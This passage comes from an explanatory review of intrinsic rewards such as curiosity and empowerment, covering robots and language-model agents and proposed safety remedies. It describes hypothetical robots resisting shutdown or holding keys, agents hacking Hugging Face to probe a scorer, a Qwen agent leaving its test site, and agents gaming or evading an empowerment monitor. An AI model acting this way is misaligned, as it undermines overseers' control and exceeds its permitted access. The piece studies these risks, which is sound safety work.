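| Different locations visited per episode | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

An intrinsic reward can therefore leave a habit of exploring that carries over to new places. The habit was useful here because the agent's task required searching. When the more fully trained version of the agent failed, it still spent most of the episode looking at new things until it ran out of steps, while an agent trained with a rival method mostly repeated itself.

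Neither study shows whether such a habit would survive long training on the task alone. That training should remove habits that reduce task reward, such as the detour to the side table, but it wouldn't discourage habits that leave the reward unchanged, such as pocketing a key on the way past. A bonus for control might therefore leave behind the behaviour that is hardest to notice from task scores.

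Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, suggest a test that researchers could adapt to find out whether a drive outlasts its reward. An agent chooses between two actions that are about equally good for its task, one of which would teach it more. A curious agent should prefer the informative action, and should lose that preference when researchers remove the intrinsic reward. If the preference remained, it would be a lasting disposition. To test for empowerment, researchers could offer two equally short routes, one of which passes a key. No one seems to have published results from a test like this for impact rewards or empowerment.

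A more thorough separation would train one policy to explore and another to do the task, then discard the explorer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that separate policies have made training more stable in older kinds of reinforcement learning, and suggests trying them with language models. The task policy would learn from what the explorer found but never receive the intrinsic reward. The explorer could still do damage during training, so it would need a simulator or a room of expendable objects. Discarding the explorer also isn't possible for a robot that has to keep learning in people's homes.

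### Rewards that wear off

Some rewards fade with repetition, as White thought effectance did, but a fading reward can still add up to an unlimited total. RIDE divides its reward by the square root of the number of visits, so if the first visit earns 1, then 100 visits earn about 18.6 in total and 10,000 earn about 198.5. A robot that doesn't discount the future can therefore increase its total without limit by continuing to visit. If each visit instead earned half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 2.

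In a fixed world, an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information, but the reward for empowerment doesn't fade over time. An agent with a master key earns as much on the thousandth day as on the first, so a designer who wanted this drive to fade would have to add that separately.

The drive also fades only in familiar situations. In a second method, Dai and colleagues trained several estimators of how well a partly written answer would turn out, and gave the language model a bonus where they disagreed. The average disagreement fell steadily over training, but it was larger on two sets of problems the model hadn't trained on. A robot with a drive like this would become less active at home and more active again in a new building, where it has learned least about what breaks.

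A robot with only one drive can get stuck in one place, which limits its side effects, and combining drives can remove that protection. Belikov proposes combining intrinsic rewards with different weaknesses. Curiosity could draw a robot away from the panel of switches, and empowerment could draw it away from the noisy television. A robot with both drives might explore much better, but it would also break more of the vases.

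### Exploring only where steps can be undone

Another approach is to restrict what the agent may try. Cohen and colleagues, in their review of safe exploration, mention methods that allow an agent to take only actions that will probably let it return to its current state. A robot following this rule could open doors and slide a vase along a table, but it couldn't push the vase off the edge.

The rule works only if the robot already knows what it can't undo. A robot that has never seen glass break may treat dropping a vase as reversible. The rule also requires only that each step can probably be undone, so the risk builds up over many steps. If each step leaves a 95% chance of getting back to the state before it, and these chances are independent, the robot has only about a 36% chance of being able to undo 20 steps. Checking each action against the starting state would prevent this build-up,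 but would also rule out more of the useful things the robot could do.

Even a perfect version of the rule wouldn't protect other people's control. A robot can take the only key and hold it all day, because it could always put the key back. It might also refuse to hand the key over, since the person might not return it. Switching itself off is another step it can't undo without help. A designer who wanted people to stay in charge would have to make exceptions for these cases.

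Designers can instead make an agent's surroundings safe to explore. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the way parents arrange a child's world so that most mistakes are recoverable: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the child leaves home, its beliefs should be accurate enough to recognise what is too dangerous to try. Robots can similarly practise in places where everything breakable is cheap, though they won't learn there which things in a house are precious.

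### Penalising states that are hard to recover from

In *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Rifel (2025) proposes using low empowerment as a warning signal. A robot that has tipped over or got stuck in a corner can do very little, so its empowerment is low. Penalising moves into such states would teach the robot to avoid them without anyone having to list them. The penalty would be strong early in training, when the robot is clumsiest, and would weaken as it acquired basic skills. Rifel plans to test this on a simulated pendulum and then on a robot that moves objects around a workspace with forbidden zones, but gives only expected results.

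The proposal protects the robot's ability to act, so it protects a vase only if the vase affects what the robot can do and sense. Many states in which people control a robot are also low-empowerment states, so a robot with this penalty would have a reason to avoid being switched off, or to keep away from someone who might hold its arm.

The penalty could still be safer than an ordinary empowerment reward if it applied only below some threshold, such as 2 bits. A robot with 3 bits would then have no reason to take a key that would give it a fourth, but it would still have a reason to resist being locked in a cupboard, because that would put it below the threshold. A threshold would therefore reduce the incentive to gain control more than the incentive to keep it.

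### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows that an agent that explores thoroughly enough eventually does everything it can. In response, they propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it currently expects to earn the most reward or lets a mentor choose. The mentor can be a person or another machine and doesn't have to be an expert.

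Mentee starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and each policy the mentor might be following. It is more likely to hand over when it expects the mentor's actions to change these probabilities a lot. The chance of handing over at a given step is

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min( 1, ηV/m )

The sum covers periods of every length m. V is the information Mentee expects to gain if the mentor acts for m steps, and η (eta) sets how readily Mentee asks. For each length, the sum includes the current estimate of V and the estimates from the previous m − 1 steps. The chance of handing over therefore stays raised for a while, which gives the mentor time to complete a longer sequence of actions. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to learn 2 bits from the mentor's next step, the one-step period adds ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 to that chance, and longer periods can add more.

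Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold with probability 1. They assume that Mentee's initial possibilities include the real environment and the mentor's real policy, that its initial uncertainty is finite, and that it doesn't give too much weight to the distant future. First, the chance that Mentee hands over to the mentor falls to zero. If that chance kept rising above some fixed level, Mentee would go on learning forever, but it has only a finite amount to learn. Second, Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it changes course if its own policy is doing worse.

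The second guarantee compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve *from Mentee's current position*, so Mentee could satisfy the guarantee even while stuck at the bottom of a well. Cohen and colleagues promise only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor. Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief when it isn't exploring.

The experiment used a grid of 100 squares with walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

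This is a good result for an agent with such an unskilled mentor, but the traps lowered its reward, so Mentee had a reason to avoid them once it had learned about them. If the designer forgot to penalize breaking a vase, the mentor might still walk around it, but Mentee doesn't have to copy the mentor and would walk straight through the vase if that saved a step. The design contains curiosity by leaving it out of the reward. Mentee uses information gain only to decide whether it or the mentor should act.

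Cohen and colleagues also considered having the mentor watch and veto dangerous actions, which would interrupt the agent less. They agree this is better if the mentor can recognise danger in time. But they think that in complicated environments a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, and so be unable to recognise the danger when the agent begins it.

### Giving a self-directed robot a purpose

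Designers can try to influence what a robot with a competence drive chooses to practise. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre et al., 2024) proposes giving such robots a *purpose*, meaning something that designers or users want from them. The robot has an internal version of the purpose, called a desire, and uses it to pick specific goals in whatever environment it is in. A robot whose purpose is tidying would spend more of its spare time practising putting things on shelves and less on unrelated activities, such as dropping spoons to hear the noise.

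Baldassarre and colleagues point out that the robot's desire may not match the purpose, and that the robot has to work out which goals serve that purpose in a particular room. They also note that desires can compete, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

The main limitation of giving a robot a purpose, as a remedy for side effects, is that it narrows what the robot practises but doesn't make it practise carefully. The robot may break a vase while learning to put one on a shelf. A purpose can also give it new instrumental reasons to seek control. A tidying robot, for example, has a use for the key to the storeroom. But it would have less reason to collect keys unrelated to tidying, so giving a robot a purpose suits one that would otherwise practise anything.

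### How far this applies to language models

Most intrinsic rewards researchers have tried on language models have little to do with changing the world. Dai and colleagues reward answers to which the model assigns low probability. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has reasoned in a similar way and rewards rarer reasoning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards reasoning steps to which the model assigned low probability, and corrects the score so that a few very improbable words don't dominate it.

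Amayuelas and colleagues argue that rewards based on a model's own output aren't really curiosity. A curious agent, in their sense, predicts how its environment will respond and chooses actions that should improve its predictions. The distinction also matters for side effects, because a model can earn a bonus for unusual reasoning without accessing any files.

A few rewards do depend on the environment, such as the penalty for repeated observations. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tried another on an agent that looks up documents to answer questions, giving it a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. An agent with only the task reward improved more, though a hardware problem stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

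Amayuelas and colleagues also name WorldLLM among the systems that fit their definition of curiosity. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it observes more, and chooses its actions using intrinsic rewards alone. Prediction error worked best as the reward, so a noisy television might well distract it. Amayuelas and colleagues consider it an open problem how to weigh such a reward against a user's request when the agent can write anything and use tools. The remedies for robots would be harder to apply to such an agent, since it is difficult to say in advance which commands it could undo.

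Without such rewards, many language-model agents seem to investigate too little. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions where agents were working. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars, one model saw instructions for getting the full solution in 97.5% of attempts and followed them in 0.5%. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks made agents less likely to investigate. Some agents may have ignored the solutions because using them looked like cheating, and all three models were weaker than the best available by late 2026.

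Agents can also seek information because it is useful. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluators METR, found that OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated scorer worked. Knowing this would have helped them pass their test, so their behavior isn't evidence of a built-in drive.

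#### Measuring a language model's empowerment

A designer who can't rule out a drive for control could at least watch for agents gaining control. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) explains the method behind the MATS project mentioned earlier. It estimates on-policy empowerment by training a neural network to pick out what the agent really saw later from a set of decoys, once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without. The more that knowing the action helps the network, the higher the estimate. In small games where empowerment could be calculated directly, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.80 to 0.94.

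In one experiment, agents had to manage an online shop but weren't logged in. They first had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value comes from estimation error. Most of the difference came from the password, which makes sense because a username is useless without one.

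The method picked out logging in without being set up to treat it as important, so it might also pick out other moments when an agent gains access to something. But the agents needed to log in to do their task, so the result reflects the access they gained, not a desire for access. Song and colleagues also point out that the measure misses indirect influence, such as changing what other people or agents believe.

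A high estimate can also be misleading. A Qwen model left the test site for real websites such as Reddit in 40% of its attempts at one set of web tasks. This raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, small models got high empowerment estimates by inventing invalid commands that produced many different error messages. Song and colleagues warn that optimising an agent for empowerment could encourage it to game the measure or explore unsafely. Penalising high estimates would have a similar problem, because an agent could lower its estimate by acting more predictably while keeping all its access.
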